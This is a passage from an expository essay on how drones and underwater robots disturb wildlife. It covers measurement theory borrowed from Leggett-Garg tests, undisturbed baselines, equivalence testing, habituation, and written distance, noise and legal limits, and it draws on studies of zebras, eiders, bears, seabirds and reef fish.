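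Kofler and Brukner also show how such a test can miss an effect. They imagine a collection of systems, half starting in each of two states. Later measurements find half in each state whether or not anyone measured earlier, yet the correlations between times violate the Leggett-Garg limit. Similarly, if half the birds in a flock are feeding at any moment, a drone might make every bird switch between feeding and looking up twice as often without changing that proportion. Comparing counts at a single moment would miss this change, so Y should be a course over time. Clemente and Kofler later proved, in *Necessary and sufficient conditions for macroscopic realism from quantum mechanics* (2015), that a suitable combination of no-signalling conditions is both necessary and sufficient for a macrorealistic description.

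Even a complete comparison of distributions can miss a disturbance. Maroney and Timpson (2014), in *Quantum- vs. Macro- Realism*, distinguish a measurement that leaves all later statistics unchanged from one that leaves the system itself unchanged. The second property implies the first, but not the reverse. Suppose that 4 per cent of birds would take off if left alone. A drone could frighten all of those into staying still and an equal number of others into taking off. The distribution would be identical, but the drone would have changed what 8 per cent of the birds did.

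Non-interference is therefore a condition on statistics, while disturbance, as defined earlier, happens to particular animals. The total variation distance is only a lower bound on the share of cases in which the drone changed the outcome. In the worked example, that share could be anywhere from 2 to 10 per cent of windows.

### The clumsiness objection

A violation of the Leggett-Garg limit may be evidence against macroscopic realism, or the experimenter may have accidentally disturbed the system while measuring it. Wilde and Mizel (2010) point out in *Addressing the clumsiness loophole in a Leggett-Garg test of macrorealism* that a stubborn believer in macroscopic realism can always give the second explanation.

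Drone tests are open to the same objection. If zebras raise their heads under a noisy quadcopter, the test does not show that filming zebras always disturbs them, because a quieter machine might not. However, this objection does not matter when deciding whether to approve the noisy quadcopter, since it disturbs the animals whether or not a better machine is possible.

Leggett and Garg's own reply was to imagine a detector that interacts with the ring only if the ring is in one particular state. When the detector stays silent, the experimenter can infer that the ring is in the other state, apparently without having touched it. By keeping only the silent runs, and repeating the experiment with a detector for the opposite state, the experimenter can collect all the statistics. A camera trap works a little like this, since a night without a flash is evidence that no animal crossed its beam. But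 an animal may have stayed away because the trap smelled of people. Similarly, Kofler and Brukner note that in Bohmian mechanics, an interpretation in which particles always have definite positions, even a silent detector alters how the system moves afterwards.

Wilde and Mizel preferred to check the measurements. They call a measurement ε-adroit if the summed absolute difference between the distributions with and without it is at most ε. This is the total variation condition without the factor of ½, so their ε is twice the e used here. They propose to show that each measurement is adroit on its own before using several together, and assume that two ε-adroit measurements have a combined effect of at most 2ε. A sceptic would then have to argue that individually harmless measurements interfere when combined.

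Wilde and Mizel find collusion unnatural in physics, but it is quite plausible in animals. A herd that ignored one flight may still be on edge when the next begins. Approving each flight separately is therefore not enough to approve a day of flights.

The most convincing reply is to measure the clumsiness. In *A strict experimental test of macroscopic realism in a superconducting flux qubit*, Knee, Kakuyanagi and colleagues (2016) used a device like the ring Leggett and Garg had in mind. They prepared it in each of its two ordinary states and recorded how much a measurement pulse changed the average of a later reading. They then applied the same pulse to a state that quantum mechanics describes as a superposition of the two. The effect exceeded the larger of the two ordinary effects by 0.063, on readings that run from −1 to 1. With seven million trials per data point, this excess was about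 84 standard deviations.

Biologists can use the same design, though they can't run seven million trials. They could first measure how animals respond when a crew arrives and sets up but does not fly, and then measure how much the response increases when the drone flies. That would show whether to improve the drone or park the truck further away.

None of these replies can fully remove the objection. Emary, Lambert and Nori (2013) conclude in *Leggett-Garg Inequalities* that no one can prove that a measurement is non-invasive. At best, an experimenter can make the alternative explanation, that a clumsy measurement disturbed the system, too contrived to accept.

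### No effect, no bias, no harm

People who ask for observation without disturbance may want the machine to have no effect on its subject, to produce an unbiased estimate, or to do no harm. A machine can meet any two of these demands and fail the third.

A drone that is only counting a herd can affect a zebra, for example by making it glance up, without harming it or making the count wrong.

Harm is a little harder to isolate, because anything that harms the subject must also affect it. But an observer can harm other animals without affecting the subject. A drone could count zebras accurately, without any of them looking up, while driving a nearby bird off its eggs.

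Distance sampling, a standard way to estimate how many animals live in an area, often gives biased estimates even when the observer has no effect on the animals. The observer travels along a line, records how far each detected animal is from it, and uses those distances to estimate how many animals went undetected. The method assumes that the observer detects animals at their initial locations. Glennie, Buckland and Thomas (2015), in *The Effect of Animal Movement on Line Transect Estimates of Abundance*, calculated how movement independent of the observer affects these estimates.

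Their simplest case is a strip in which the observer sees every animal. The strip extends a distance w to each side of the line, and the observer travels at speed v and sees a distance l ahead. Each point in the strip is then in view for a time l/v, during which animals can walk in from the sides. If they move in random directions at a speed u no greater than v, the count is too high by a proportion

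ul / (πwv).

Suppose a drone flies at 9 metres a second and sees 50 metres ahead and 50 metres to each side, and the animals move at 3 metres a second. The formula gives an error of 1/(3π), or 10.6 per cent. The drone counts as many animals as it would in a strip 110.6 metres wide if they stood still, but the biologist divides the count by the area of a strip 100 metres wide. The error is usually smaller when detection falls off with distance from the line. In Glennie and colleagues' simulations of that case, it did not reach 10 per cent until animals moved at 80 per cent of the observer's speed.

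When animals move in response to an observer, the observer has disturbed them, and their movement also biases the observations. Palka and Hammond (2001), in *Accounting for responsive movement in line transect estimates of abundance*, studied this in ship surveys of the North Atlantic. They used the animals' headings to determine whether the animals were responding to the ship and at what distance the response began. Harbour porpoises, minke whales and white-sided dolphins avoided the ship, while white-beaked dolphins approached it.

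Corrected estimates for these populations were between 1.4 and 2.7 times the uncorrected ones. At the upper end, the ordinary method would have missed well over half the animals. The correction also raised the estimate for white-beaked dolphins, which is odd because attraction alone should inflate a count. Perhaps the estimate rose because the method used two teams of observers, which can also correct for animals that one team overlooks.

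These two kinds of movement call for conflicting remedies. Looking further ahead helps an observer detect animals before they react, but it also gives unconcerned animals more time to wander into view. Glennie and colleagues recommend looking far ahead when animals do respond, because responsive movement often causes the larger bias. If animals ignored a drone, it could look less far ahead, which would also reduce the bias from animals wandering into view.

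### Zero disturbance and the tolerance

Zero disturbance is a coherent demand, but whether any machine can meet it depends on Y. A satellite photographs zebras using sunlight that has already bounced off them, which seems unlikely to affect when they raise their heads. A drone overhead will at least change the air pressure at their ears, so no drone could meet a tolerance of zero if Y included every physical detail of the animal. *Quantum coherence and Leggett-Garg inequality* (2026) similarly describes non-invasive measurement in physics as an idealization that nobody achieves in practice.

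Even if a drone had no effect on Y, nobody could prove it. As Wilde and Mizel say of measuring devices, tests can refute the claim that a device is non-invasive but can never establish it once and for all. Field data can show at most that the distance is probably below some figure, and the smaller the figure, the more data this takes. In the worked example, a biologist would need about 1,860 independent windows with the drone and as many without, or roughly 310 hours of each, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between 0.04 and 0.06 at the usual 5 per cent significance threshold. Detecting a difference half as large would take about four times as long.

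In practice, the tolerance must therefore be positive, which means accepting some disturbance. The tolerance must also apply to a stated period. If the limit for a whole eight-hour day is 0.02, the simplest way to guarantee it is to allow each ten-minute window a distance of only about 0.0004. A drone that reached 0.02 in every window would be far over the limit by the end of the day.

Total variation also gives all events the same weight. A tolerance of 0.02 per flight would permit a drone that makes one herd in fifty glance up, or one that makes one herd in fifty stampede. Serious events therefore need a separate, much lower limit, but it takes many flights to show that a drone meets it. After 300 independent flights without a stampede, a biologist could conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that the probability of a stampede on a given flight was below about 1 per cent.

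## The undisturbed baseline and how to estimate it

The condition d(P₁, P₀) ≤ e compares the behaviour of observed animals with that of the same animals unobserved, but nobody has a record of the unobserved behaviour. Every record comes from a person, camera, collar or other instrument that might have changed the behaviour. Researchers therefore replace P₀ with Pᵣ, the distribution they get from a reference observer that they expect to disturb the animals very little.

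Total variation distance obeys the triangle inequality, so

d(P₁, P₀) ≤ d(P₁, Pᵣ) + d(Pᵣ, P₀).

Suppose that a hidden camera records zebras with and without a drone overhead, and the two distributions of behaviour differ by 0.02. If the camera alone could have shifted the zebras' behaviour by up to 0.03, then their behaviour under the drone could differ from their unobserved behaviour by as much as 0.05. More footage would improve the estimate of the drone's added effect, but not of the camera's own effect. Researchers need separate evidence, or an argument, that the camera has little effect.

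### Earlier records and unexposed animals

The simplest baseline is a record from before the machine arrives. Using it means assuming that nothing else would have changed in the meantime and that the record ends before the disturbance begins.

The second assumption can fail easily. Campbell, Huddleston and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of attraction and avoidance behaviors of fish*, placed cameras on the seabed at the Florida Middle Grounds, a reef area in the Gulf of Mexico. They then sent an autonomous vehicle, a vehicle piloted through a cable, and a vehicle towed by a ship past the cameras. They counted fish from about a minute before each pass to about a minute after. At its target speed of half a metre a second, the autonomous vehicle was only about 30 metres away when the count began. A fish that reacts at 40 metres would already have reacted, so the baseline would include its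 reaction. The towed vehicle was much faster, so it was more than 100 metres away at the same point.

Repeated passes make this worse. Snappers and porgies fled from both the towed and the piloted vehicle. They returned soon after the towed vehicle left but not after the piloted one did, perhaps because its cable stayed in the water. Fewer of them were nearby with each additional pass of the piloted vehicle. If a researcher took a new baseline before every pass, each later pass would be compared with an already depleted reef, and the results would not show the accumulated loss.

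A control site helps with changes that have nothing to do with the machine. Suppose that zebras at one site raise their heads 6 times a minute before a week of flights and 10 times during it, while at a site without flights the rate goes from 5 to 7. The estimated effect of the flights is

(10 − 6) − (7 − 5) = 2,

rather than 4. This is called a before-after-control-impact design, and it assumes that both sites would have changed by the same amount without the drone. It also assumes that the disturbance stays at the first site. If frightened zebras run to the control site and alarm the herd there, the estimate will be too low.

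The control can also be the same animals on another day. *Does watching a monkey change its behaviour?* (Crofoot, Lambert and colleagues, 2010) used this design on white-faced capuchins on Barro Colorado Island, Panama. Seven monkeys from four groups wore radio collars, and radio towers estimated each monkey's position every ten minutes, whether or not anyone was following it. The researchers matched each period of following with the same hours on the nearest day when nobody followed that group.

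The monkeys moved at an average of 6.1 metres a minute when followed and 6.3 when not, and they were active for 56 per cent of the time when followed and 57 per cent when not. Neither difference was statistically significant. Activity rose from 53 per cent in the first half of the study to 60 per cent in the second, probably because food became easier to find, so it was important to match the days. If the researchers had left the monkeys alone for three months and then followed them for three, they might well have attributed the rise to their own presence.

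The result is reassuring about large effects but provides little evidence about small ones. The towers misplaced a collar by 42 metres on average. If the errors in successive positions were independent, a motionless monkey would seem to travel about 60 metres in ten minutes, which is as far as the average monkey in the study appeared to go. Errors at the same spot are probably similar, which would make this false movement smaller, but it could still easily hide a slight change of pace. Crofoot and colleagues also point out that the monkeys may have spent more of their active time watching for danger when followed, which the collars could not detect. If a monkey followed on Monday was still nervous on Tuesday, using Tuesday as the control would hide part of the effect.

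### A second sensor

Another approach is to record the animals with a separate instrument that disturbs them less than the machine does. The seabed cameras at the Florida Middle Grounds recorded reactions that a camera on a passing vehicle would probably have missed or misread. Campbell and colleagues sorted the fish into five groups by how they responded:

| Fish | Response to a vehicle | Likely effect on the vehicle's count |
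|---|---|---|
| Jacks, mackerels | Chase it and keep up | Too high, because the same fish are counted repeatedly |
| Groupers, wrasses | Chase it briefly | Small |
| Snappers, porgies | Flee sideways before it arrives | Too low |
| Some damselfish, jawfish | Hide in the reef below | Too low, though the fish are still there |
| Butterflyfish, filefish | Stay but become more active | Uncertain, because active fish are easier to see |

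A single correction factor for all fish would therefore be useless, because some species' counts need to be reduced and others increased. The study did not have the data to calculate the right factor even for one species, because nobody knew how many fish were actually on the reef.

The seabed cameras also affected the fish. Jacks and barracuda came to inspect them and then lost interest, and the number of fish in view fell for about 45 minutes before levelling off. The researchers usually spent two to three hours fixing the cameras' positions before sending in a vehicle, so the fish had time to settle. But a level count shows only that the fish's response had stopped changing, since a species that permanently avoided the cameras would also produce one.

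Even an instrument that stays in place for months can attract animals. *Deep-sea cabled video-observatory provides insights into the behavior at depth* describes a site 645 metres down off British Columbia that at least six young male elephant seals visited. Four kept returning over periods of 11 to 30 days, possibly by following the noise of its sonar to a place where they had learned to expect food. The paper calls this a "dinner bell" effect. Anyone who used that site as the undisturbed baseline for elephant seals would overestimate how often they feed there.

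An instrument can be the disturbance in one study and the reference in another. *Effects of Recreational Boats on Harbour Porpoise Swimming Speed and Surfacing Interval* (Till, Palmqvist and colleagues) used two synchronised drones as the reference for measuring how porpoises react to boats. *Fish Avoidance of Ships During Acoustic Surveys* (Evans, Rudstam and colleagues, 2023) compared survey ships with quiet uncrewed boats on two lakes and concluded that fish avoidance was minimal in water deeper than five metres. This is good evidence about the ships only if fish ignore the quiet boats, because the counts would also agree if both kinds of vessel drove away the same share of fish.

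Echosounders extend the comparison to animals still beyond a camera's range. In *Schrödinger's fish*, Benoit-Bird, Waluk and colleagues (2023) mounted echosounders on two underwater robots and tracked midwater animals up to 200 metres ahead, at depths from 25 to 1,000 metres. The animals furthest ahead can serve as a baseline for those nearby, provided they have not already reacted to the robot or the echosounder's sound.

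Animals may detect even a very quiet instrument. *Harnessing the potential of a silent mesopelagic observation system* (Sapiie, Freeman and colleagues, 2025) describes a battery-powered frame carrying lamps, a camera and echosounders, which let the team switch off their boat's engine while the frame was in the water. On one dive off Bermuda, a rising layer of animals stopped at a depth of about 150 metres. When the team lowered the frame towards the layer, it stayed about 20 metres below the frame. The layer disappeared when they lowered the frame further, but they had also restarted the engine. A migrating layer seemed to avoid the frame on both dives, but only one dive produced data good enough to analyse, so this is at most a hint that the animals detected it.

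On the dive the team could analyse, animals within about ten metres of the frame tended to swim towards it and those slightly further off tended to swim away, whether the lamps were on or off. The pattern was weak, with distance accounting for about 7 per cent of the variation in the animals' velocity. The team found no consistent effect of the lamps, but they switched the lamps on and off for only about half an hour and could easily have missed one.

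### Watching from further away

A sensor far enough away should not affect the animals at all, but it records less detail. *Acoustic and visual monitoring of Peale's dolphins* reports that observers on the shore of the Magellan Strait could identify the species fairly easily but could describe the dolphins' behaviour only tentatively, in very simple categories. Underwater recordings added information at night, with much less disturbance than a boat would cause. A shore-based baseline could show whether dolphins leave when a drone arrives, but probably not whether they feed less.

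Estimating the baseline with a sensor placed beyond the distance at which animals react is also circular, because measuring that distance requires a baseline. Researchers usually measure the distance by the first visible reaction, so a sensor just outside it could still raise animals' heart rates.

If no sensor is far enough away, researchers can observe at several levels of exposure and extrapolate to zero. Suppose that zebras raise their heads 10 times a minute with a drone 30 metres up, 7 times at 60 metres and 6.25 times at 120 metres. If the extra head-raising is proportional to the intensity of the sound, which falls with the square of the distance, the three figures fit exactly:

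rate = 6 + 4 × (30/height)².

The undisturbed rate would then be 6. But if the extra is proportional to 30/height rather than its square, the best-fitting straight line gives an undisturbed rate of 4.75. That line misses the three figures by at most about 0.3, well within the noise of most field counts. The drone at 120 metres causes an extra 0.25 head-raises a minute under the first model and about 1.3 under the second, roughly five times as many.

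Both models also assume that the response fades smoothly. If a zebra raises its head more often whenever it can hear a drone, the rate will drop suddenly at the height where the sound becomes inaudible. Data from audible flights can't reveal that drop. At least one flight has to be too high for the zebra to hear, and the researcher then has little need to extrapolate.

Exposure is also hard to reduce to a single number. Campbell and colleagues found that more groupers and wrasses appeared when the autonomous vehicle travelled higher above the seabed, but fewer when the towed one did. The midwater robot that Scholin (2025) describes in *Oceanography in the Age of Intelligent Robots and a Changing Climate* is quieter than the cable-controlled vehicles whose surveys it repeats, but it travels faster. Less noise might calm the animals while more speed alarms them, so a researcher could not say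 which vehicle is closer to zero exposure.

### Eleven eiders

Even with a good baseline, a study may be too small to show that an animal was undisturbed. *A colonial-nesting seabird shows no heart-rate response to drone-based population surveys* is a useful example because the researchers measured physiology and tested an ordinary survey flight. On an island in Nunavut, Canada, where common eiders nest on the ground, they replaced one egg in each of 11 nests with a plastic egg containing microphones. On 29 June 2019 a quadcopter surveyed the island from 30 metres up, and the researchers counted heartbeats in 93 ten-second samples. Some samples came from about two hours before the flights, and the rest from when the drone was within 150 metres of the nest, between 150 and 300 metres away, or further off.

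No bird left its nest, and heart rate did not differ significantly between the four conditions (p = 0.82). With the drone within 150 metres, the estimated heart rate was about 5 per cent below the baseline, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly 18 per cent below to 9 per cent above. As the baseline was about 105 beats a minute, the data are compatible with an average rise of nine beats, but not with a doubling like that of the greylag geese during the fireworks.

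Several features of the study could have hidden a response. The researchers needed clear audio, so they avoided moments when a bird was moving on its nest, when its heart also tends to beat faster. A ten-second sample from the middle of a longer period could miss a brief spike as the drone passed overhead. The birds may have been partly habituated by practice flights and other drone projects that season. The team had installed some of the eggs only the day before, so the baseline heart rates may have been slightly high. The researchers acknowledge the earlier flights and the possible bias from discarding unclear audio, and they recommend testing whether responses change over successive flights.

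None of this suggests that the drone disturbed the eiders. The study is decent evidence that this kind of survey causes no large, sustained rise in their heart rate. It is weaker evidence that any effect stays within a narrow tolerance. The p-value of 0.82 does not strengthen that evidence, because a small or noisy study will usually give a high p-value even when there is a real effect. If regulators accepted "no significant difference" as proof that a drone is harmless, applicants could most easily win approval by collecting very little data.

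### Testing for equivalence

Equivalence testing removes that incentive by reversing the burden of proof. Let Δ be the true change that the machine causes and m the largest acceptable change, which the researcher has to choose before seeing the data. An ordinary significance test starts by assuming that Δ is zero. An equivalence test starts by assuming that the change is at least m in one direction or the other, and the machine passes only if the data reject both

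Δ ≤ −m and Δ ≥ m.

The usual method is a one-sided test of each at the 5 per cent level. This is the same as calculating a 90 per cent confidence interval for Δ and checking that it lies entirely between −m and m. For the eiders with the drone within 150 metres, that interval runs from about 16 per cent below the baseline to 6 per cent above, so the drone would have passed if m were 20 per cent but failed if it were 10 per cent.

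Narrow margins need a lot of data. Suppose that an event, such as a bird taking off, happens in 5 per cent of ten-minute windows without a drone, and a biologist wants to show that a drone shifts this by no more than 2 percentage points. If the drone really has no effect, the number of windows needed in each arm of the study for an 80 per cent chance of passing is about

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.02² ≈ 2,030.

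The 1.645 comes from the 5 per cent level of each test. The 1.282 comes from the 80 per cent power, because the 20 per cent chance of failing is split between the two tests. The biologist would need about 340 hours of observation with the drone and another 340 without it.

The table's middle column shows how often an ordinary test at the 5 per cent level would find no significant difference when the drone had raised the rate from 5 to 7 per cent. The last column shows how often a drone with no effect would pass the equivalence test.

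| Windows in each arm | Drone that adds 2 points: "no significant difference" | Drone with no effect: passes equivalence test |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 87% | 0% |
| 500 | 73% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 53% | 32% |
| 2,000 | 24% | 79% |
| 4,000 | 4% | 99% |

With 200 windows in each arm, a drone that had increased take-offs by two fifths would usually pass the ordinary test. No drone would pass the equivalence test at that sample size, because the confidence interval would be wider than the acceptable range. At any sample size, a drone that adds 2 points has at most about a 5 per cent chance of passing the equivalence test.

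These figures assume independent windows, and windows from the same day usually are not, since a windy morning or a nearby fox affects many of them. Suppose that the biologist decides each morning whether to fly all day or not at all, and that any two of the 48 windows in an eight-hour day have a correlation of 0.05. Then the number of windows needed rises by a factor of

1 + (48 − 1) × 0.05 = 3.35,

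or from about 42 days in each arm to about 142. Switching between flying and not flying within a day could reduce this, but only if the birds recover quickly after each flight.

Few field projects can collect 284 days of observations for one species and one type of drone. The others can accept a wider margin, choose a measure that varies less, or pool data from several sites. If they can do none of these, it is more honest to report the confidence interval than to say that the drone had no effect.

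### When the baseline moves

Habituation complicates every comparison so far, because the animals change between the first flight and the last. Ditmer and colleagues studied this in five captive black bears with implanted heart monitors. They flew a quadcopter 15 metres above the bears' enclosure five times a day, two days a week, for four weeks. Each bear's heart rate rose by at least 40 beats a minute on at least one flight. The researchers counted the bears as habituated once the average peak was no more than 10 beats above the baseline on consecutive flight days. They reached that point in the third week, after 20 flights, though most individual bears did not stay below 10 until the fourth. After 118 days without flights, the bears reacted about as little as they had at the end of the first series.

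These bears were already used to people and lawnmowers, so wild bears might take longer to get used to drones. The researchers calculated a new baseline each flight day from the half hour before the first flight. If weeks of flights had gradually raised the bears' resting heart rates, the baseline would have risen too, and the peaks would have looked smaller even if the bears were no calmer. There is no particular reason to think this happened, but a comparison with bears never exposed to drones would have ruled it out. Ditmer and colleagues caution that frequent flights may have chronic effects they did not measure.

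Whether a habituated animal is undisturbed depends on what "without the observer" means. If it means without the drone today, a bear whose heart rate no longer rises is close to undisturbed, at least by that measure, but if it means without any drone ever, the bear has changed, because it has learned to ignore a mechanical noise. Ditmer and colleagues worry that this could make bears less wary of other human threats, and note that bears may rely on traffic noise to avoid dangerous roads. That effect would appear when the bear crossed a road, perhaps months after the last flight.

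An animal may also stop fleeing but still avoid the observer. *Intolerant baboons avoid observer proximity, creating biased inter-individual association patterns* describes a group of chacma baboons that people had been habituating since about 2005. The group met the usual standard for habituation, which is that the animals no longer flee in alarm or threaten people. But when researchers walked up to individual baboons, almost 99 per cent of the approaches ended with the animal calmly moving away, much as a low-ranking baboon makes room for a dominant one. The researchers concluded that the baboons may treat an observer as a high-level social threat.

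Threats are not always a reliable sign either. In one of the capuchin groups that Crofoot and colleagues studied, monkeys threatened observers more often as the months went by. The researchers think these monkeys may have been growing more comfortable, because they showed no other signs of fear, often came within a metre or two, and regularly threaten harmless things such as rocks.

The capuchin study compared habituated monkeys that people were following with habituated monkeys that people were not following. It therefore estimated the effect of being followed for a day, but not the effect of the preceding months of contact. That may be enough for a biologist who only wants to know whether today's footage is typical of this group. For a claim about how capuchins behave in general, a group that people have never followed is a better baseline, but such a group is hard to study because it is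 not habituated.

The same choice arises in testing a drone. If the test herd has already experienced 20 flights, the drone may pass largely because the animals are used to it, and the next herd it films may never have heard a drone. A test meant to cover new herds therefore has to include some animals on their first exposure, and each animal can be used this way only once.

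## Written limits on distance, height, noise and group reaction

Regulators, conservation groups and field teams write limits on things that a pilot or an autopilot can measure, such as a drone's height or the share of a bird colony in the air, because nobody can run an equivalence test before every flight. Each of these measurements is a proxy for the disturbance itself. An autopilot can check many times a second that the drone is at least 50 metres up, but a 50-metre limit protects nesting terns only if they rarely react to drones above that height, which someone has to establish by experiment.

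### Seven bird species in the Wadden Sea

Distance limits are usually based on flight initiation distance, which is how near something can come before an animal flees. Velilla, Hijner and colleagues (2025), in *Best practice guidance for recreational and professional drones near colonial breeding birds*, measured it for seven species at ten colonies in the Dutch Wadden Sea. In May and June 2021, before the eggs hatched, they flew two drone models towards the colonies at 5 metres a second, at heights between 5 and 50 metres.

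Some birds in a colony are always coming and going, so the researchers first watched the colonies for four to eight hours. Every five minutes they recorded the percentage of birds in the air when no person or bird of prey was near. The averages ranged from 1.1 to 8.8 per cent, so the researchers rounded up and counted a colony as disturbed when more than 10 per cent of its birds were airborne in response to the drone.

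By that standard, 111 of 1,492 flights caused a disturbance, or 7.4 per cent. The reaction distances in the table run in a straight line from the drone to the nearest edge of the colony,

√(horizontal distance² + height²),

because the researchers could not locate every bird. They could not tell herring gulls from lesser black-backed gulls and so combined them.

| Species | Flights | Share causing disturbance | Average reaction distance | Longest reaction distance | Recommended horizontal limit |
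|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common tern | 180 | 16.1% | 68 m | 173 m | 170 m |
| Sandwich tern | 77 | 16.9% | 78 m | 158 m | 160 m |
| Black-headed gull | 339 | 5.6% | 26 m | 126 m | 110 m |
| Herring and lesser black-backed gulls | 405 | 12.1% | 25 m | 67 m | 50 m |
| Great cormorant | 214 | 0.5% | One case | 6 m | 50 m |
| Eurasian spoonbill | 277 | 0% | No cases | No cases | 50 m |

The overall 7.4 per cent is a poor estimate of how often a drone disturbs these birds. After a disturbance, the team continued only at greater heights, so it made the fewest low flights over the most sensitive species. Every flight at 20 metres over Sandwich terns caused a disturbance, and the team did not go lower. The total number of flights also seems to count some twice. At three mixed colonies, the paper lists the same number of flights for two species. If these were the same flights, the team made about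 1,211 in all.

A single threshold of 10 per cent is much stricter for some colonies than for others. A colony that normally has 8.8 per cent of its birds in the air needs only a slight increase to reach the threshold, and may often pass it with no drone nearby. The number in the air has to rise about ninefold in a colony where 1.1 per cent is normal. An engineer could set the limit relative to each colony's baseline, but this would require watching each colony for several hours.

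Velilla and colleagues warn that their threshold misses some disturbance. They did not measure heart rates or stress hormones, and they did not count a bird as disturbed if it stared at the drone without taking off. They mention an earlier study that counted vigilance and found imperial cormorants among the most sensitive of its seabirds. Great cormorants are a different species and may be calmer, but how each study measured disturbance could also explain the difference.

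Velilla and colleagues recommend setting the limit at the longest reaction distance recorded, because many reactions begin beyond the average distance. They recorded 19 disturbances of black-headed gulls, and if the next one came from the same distribution, there would still be a 1 in 20 chance that it would begin further away than any of the 19. Their limit for this species is slightly too short for their own data, because it allows a drone 110 metres to the side of a colony and 50 metres up, which is about 121 metres away, and the gulls once reacted at 126 metres. At some colonies the drone took off only 85 metres away, so the study could not have recorded a reaction at 150 metres there.

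A programmer would also have to work out how the limits combine. Velilla and colleagues recommend staying at least 170 metres from common terns horizontally and at least 50 metres up. They also recommend heights above 50 metres for mapping and counting most species, but that work normally means flying over the colony, and a drone directly above a tern is inside the 170-metre horizontal limit.

### A reaction distance from a curve

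Cai and colleagues wanted a similar limit for underwater robots near reef fish. They placed a printed marker beside each coral head filmed by their fixed cameras, so that they could tell when the robot was directly overhead. Between passes, the robot waited about four metres away for at least a minute. The researchers then marked every fish by hand in one video frame from each pass and one from each wait, and measured each fish's distance from the coral in the image.

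The researchers made nearly 200 passes at four sites, but many were hard to use because of murky water, bad light or too few fish. The published analysis covers 46 passes at three sites. Fish moved towards the coral more during passes than during waits, with p-values of 0.00012 at Tektite, 0.0000031 at Joel's Shoal and 4.6 × 10⁻⁷⁰ at Booby Rock. These figures exaggerate the strength of the evidence, because the test treats each fish as an independent observation, and fish in the same frame tend to move together. The response was strongest at Booby Rock. Tektite is popular with tourists, so its fish may be more used to disturbance, while Joel's Shoal had few fish, which already stayed near the coral.

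To find a safe distance, Cai and colleagues proposed a logistic curve, which has an S shape:

f(x) = H + (C − H) / (1 + e^(−k(x − x₀))).

Here x is the robot's distance from the shelter or the fish, and f(x) is the fish's predicted average distance from shelter. C is that average when nothing disturbs the fish, and H is the average when they are hiding. x₀ is the robot's distance at which f(x) is halfway between H and C. k sets how steep the curve is there, and e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. When the robot is far away, the exponential term is close to zero and f(x) is close to C.

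The curve never quite reaches C, so someone has to choose a fraction α of the normal distance that is good enough. Setting f(x) = αC and rearranging gives

e^(−k(x − x₀)) = (1 − α)C / (αC − H),

and taking logarithms gives the reaction distance:

x = x₀ + (1/k) ln[(αC − H) / ((1 − α)C)].

This has a solution only if α is greater than H/C and less than 1.

Suppose, with invented figures, that fish normally stay 100 centimetres from shelter and hide at 40 centimetres, that k is 2 per metre and that the midpoint is 2 metres. If the fish must keep 95 per cent of their normal distance, the robot has to stay

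2 + ½ ln(55/5) ≈ 3.2 metres

away. If they must keep 99 per cent, the distance is 2 + ½ ln(59/1), or about 4.0 metres. Each further tenfold reduction in the permitted change adds about 1.15 metres, and no finite distance would satisfy a limit of zero change.

The permitted change is in an average, and an average of 95 centimetres could mean that every fish moved slightly closer to the coral, or that one fish in twelve hid completely while the others ignored the robot. This reaction distance is not quite a flight initiation distance in the usual sense, since it need not be the distance at which any particular fish fled. The seabird distances also describe a group, but they are the distances at which more than a tenth of it was airborne, so a fish's reaction distance and a tern's are different proxies.

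Cai and colleagues suggest that designers try to reduce both x₀ and k. A smaller x₀ shortens the reaction distance, but a smaller k lengthens it for any strict limit. In the invented example, halving k to 1 would increase the 95 per cent distance from 3.2 to 4.4 metres. The fish would react less sharply as the robot came close but begin reacting from further away.

Another problem is that the researchers estimated C while the robot was waiting only four metres from the marker. If k is 1, the fish in the example would still be reacting at that distance and would average about 93 centimetres from shelter instead of 100. An engineer who took 93 as normal and required 95 per cent of it would let the robot come within 3.4 metres, a metre too close. This may also be a problem at the real reef, because passes as high as 4.5 metres still affected the fish at Booby Rock.

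The researchers could not measure exact distances in the field with single cameras, so they fitted the curve to time. They estimated that the fish at Booby Rock reacted about 13 seconds before the robot was overhead on low passes and about 16 seconds before on high ones. Thirteen seconds corresponds to 2.6 metres if the robot moves at 0.2 metres a second, and 6.5 metres if it moves at 0.5 metres a second. A robot would need the reaction distance in metres before it could use it as a limit.

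### Noise and hearing

A noise limit can account for what each species hears. In 2021 Isla Duporge and colleagues published a method for doing this, which their research group, WildCRU, outlines in *Optimal flight altitude to minimise acoustic drone disturbance to wildlife*. The method starts from an audiogram, a curve of the quietest sound an animal can hear at each pitch. The researchers filter the drone's noise through this curve, so that sound at pitches the animal hears poorly counts for less. They then look for the lowest height at which the remaining noise falls below an acceptable level or flying higher would bring no significant benefit.

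Suppose that the filtered noise is 50 decibels at 10 metres and the acceptable level is 35. These figures are also invented. Sound from a small source in open air falls by 20 log₁₀(r) decibels when the distance grows by a factor of r, so the drone would have to fly at

10 × 10^(15/20) ≈ 56 metres.

For a species whose hearing is 10 decibels less sensitive at those pitches, a height of 18 metres would be enough. A single minimum height would be too low for the more sensitive species or higher than necessary for the other.

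Each doubling of height cuts the noise by about 6 decibels, so a drone at 10 metres has to climb 10 metres for that reduction, and a drone at 100 metres has to climb 100. Under the alternative criterion, the method can stop once flying higher brings little benefit, even if the noise is still above the acceptable level. The height recommended for a loud drone may therefore be one at which the animals can still hear it.

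The calculation also leaves out sight, which matters more than sound for some species. An audiogram can't show what a sound means to an animal, and some species may be alarmed by a faint buzz while others ignore a loud one. Velilla and colleagues add that the effect of noise depends on background sound, how sound travels at the site and whether the species detects predators by ear. A drone also gets louder when it changes speed or height, so an autopilot that keeps to a height derived from steady hovering could exceed the intended noise limit whenever the drone accelerates or corrects for a gust.

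### Harassment in United States law

Some laws limit the effect on the animal and leave the pilot to work out how to avoid it. The US Marine Mammal Protection Act prohibits harassing marine mammals without authorisation. Its definition of harassment, in *Title 16* of the U.S. Code, begins with "any act of pursuit, torment, or annoyance" and distinguishes Level A harassment, which concerns injury, from Level B, which concerns disturbance. Since 2003, a separate definition has applied to military readiness activities and to scientific research by or on behalf of the federal government.

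| | Ordinary definition | Military readiness and federal research |
|---|---|---|
| Level A | "has the potential to injure" a marine mammal or stock in the wild | "injures or has the significant potential to injure" one |
| Level B | "has the potential to disturb" one by disrupting behavioural patterns | "disturbs or is likely to disturb" one by disrupting natural behavioural patterns until they are "abandoned or significantly altered" |

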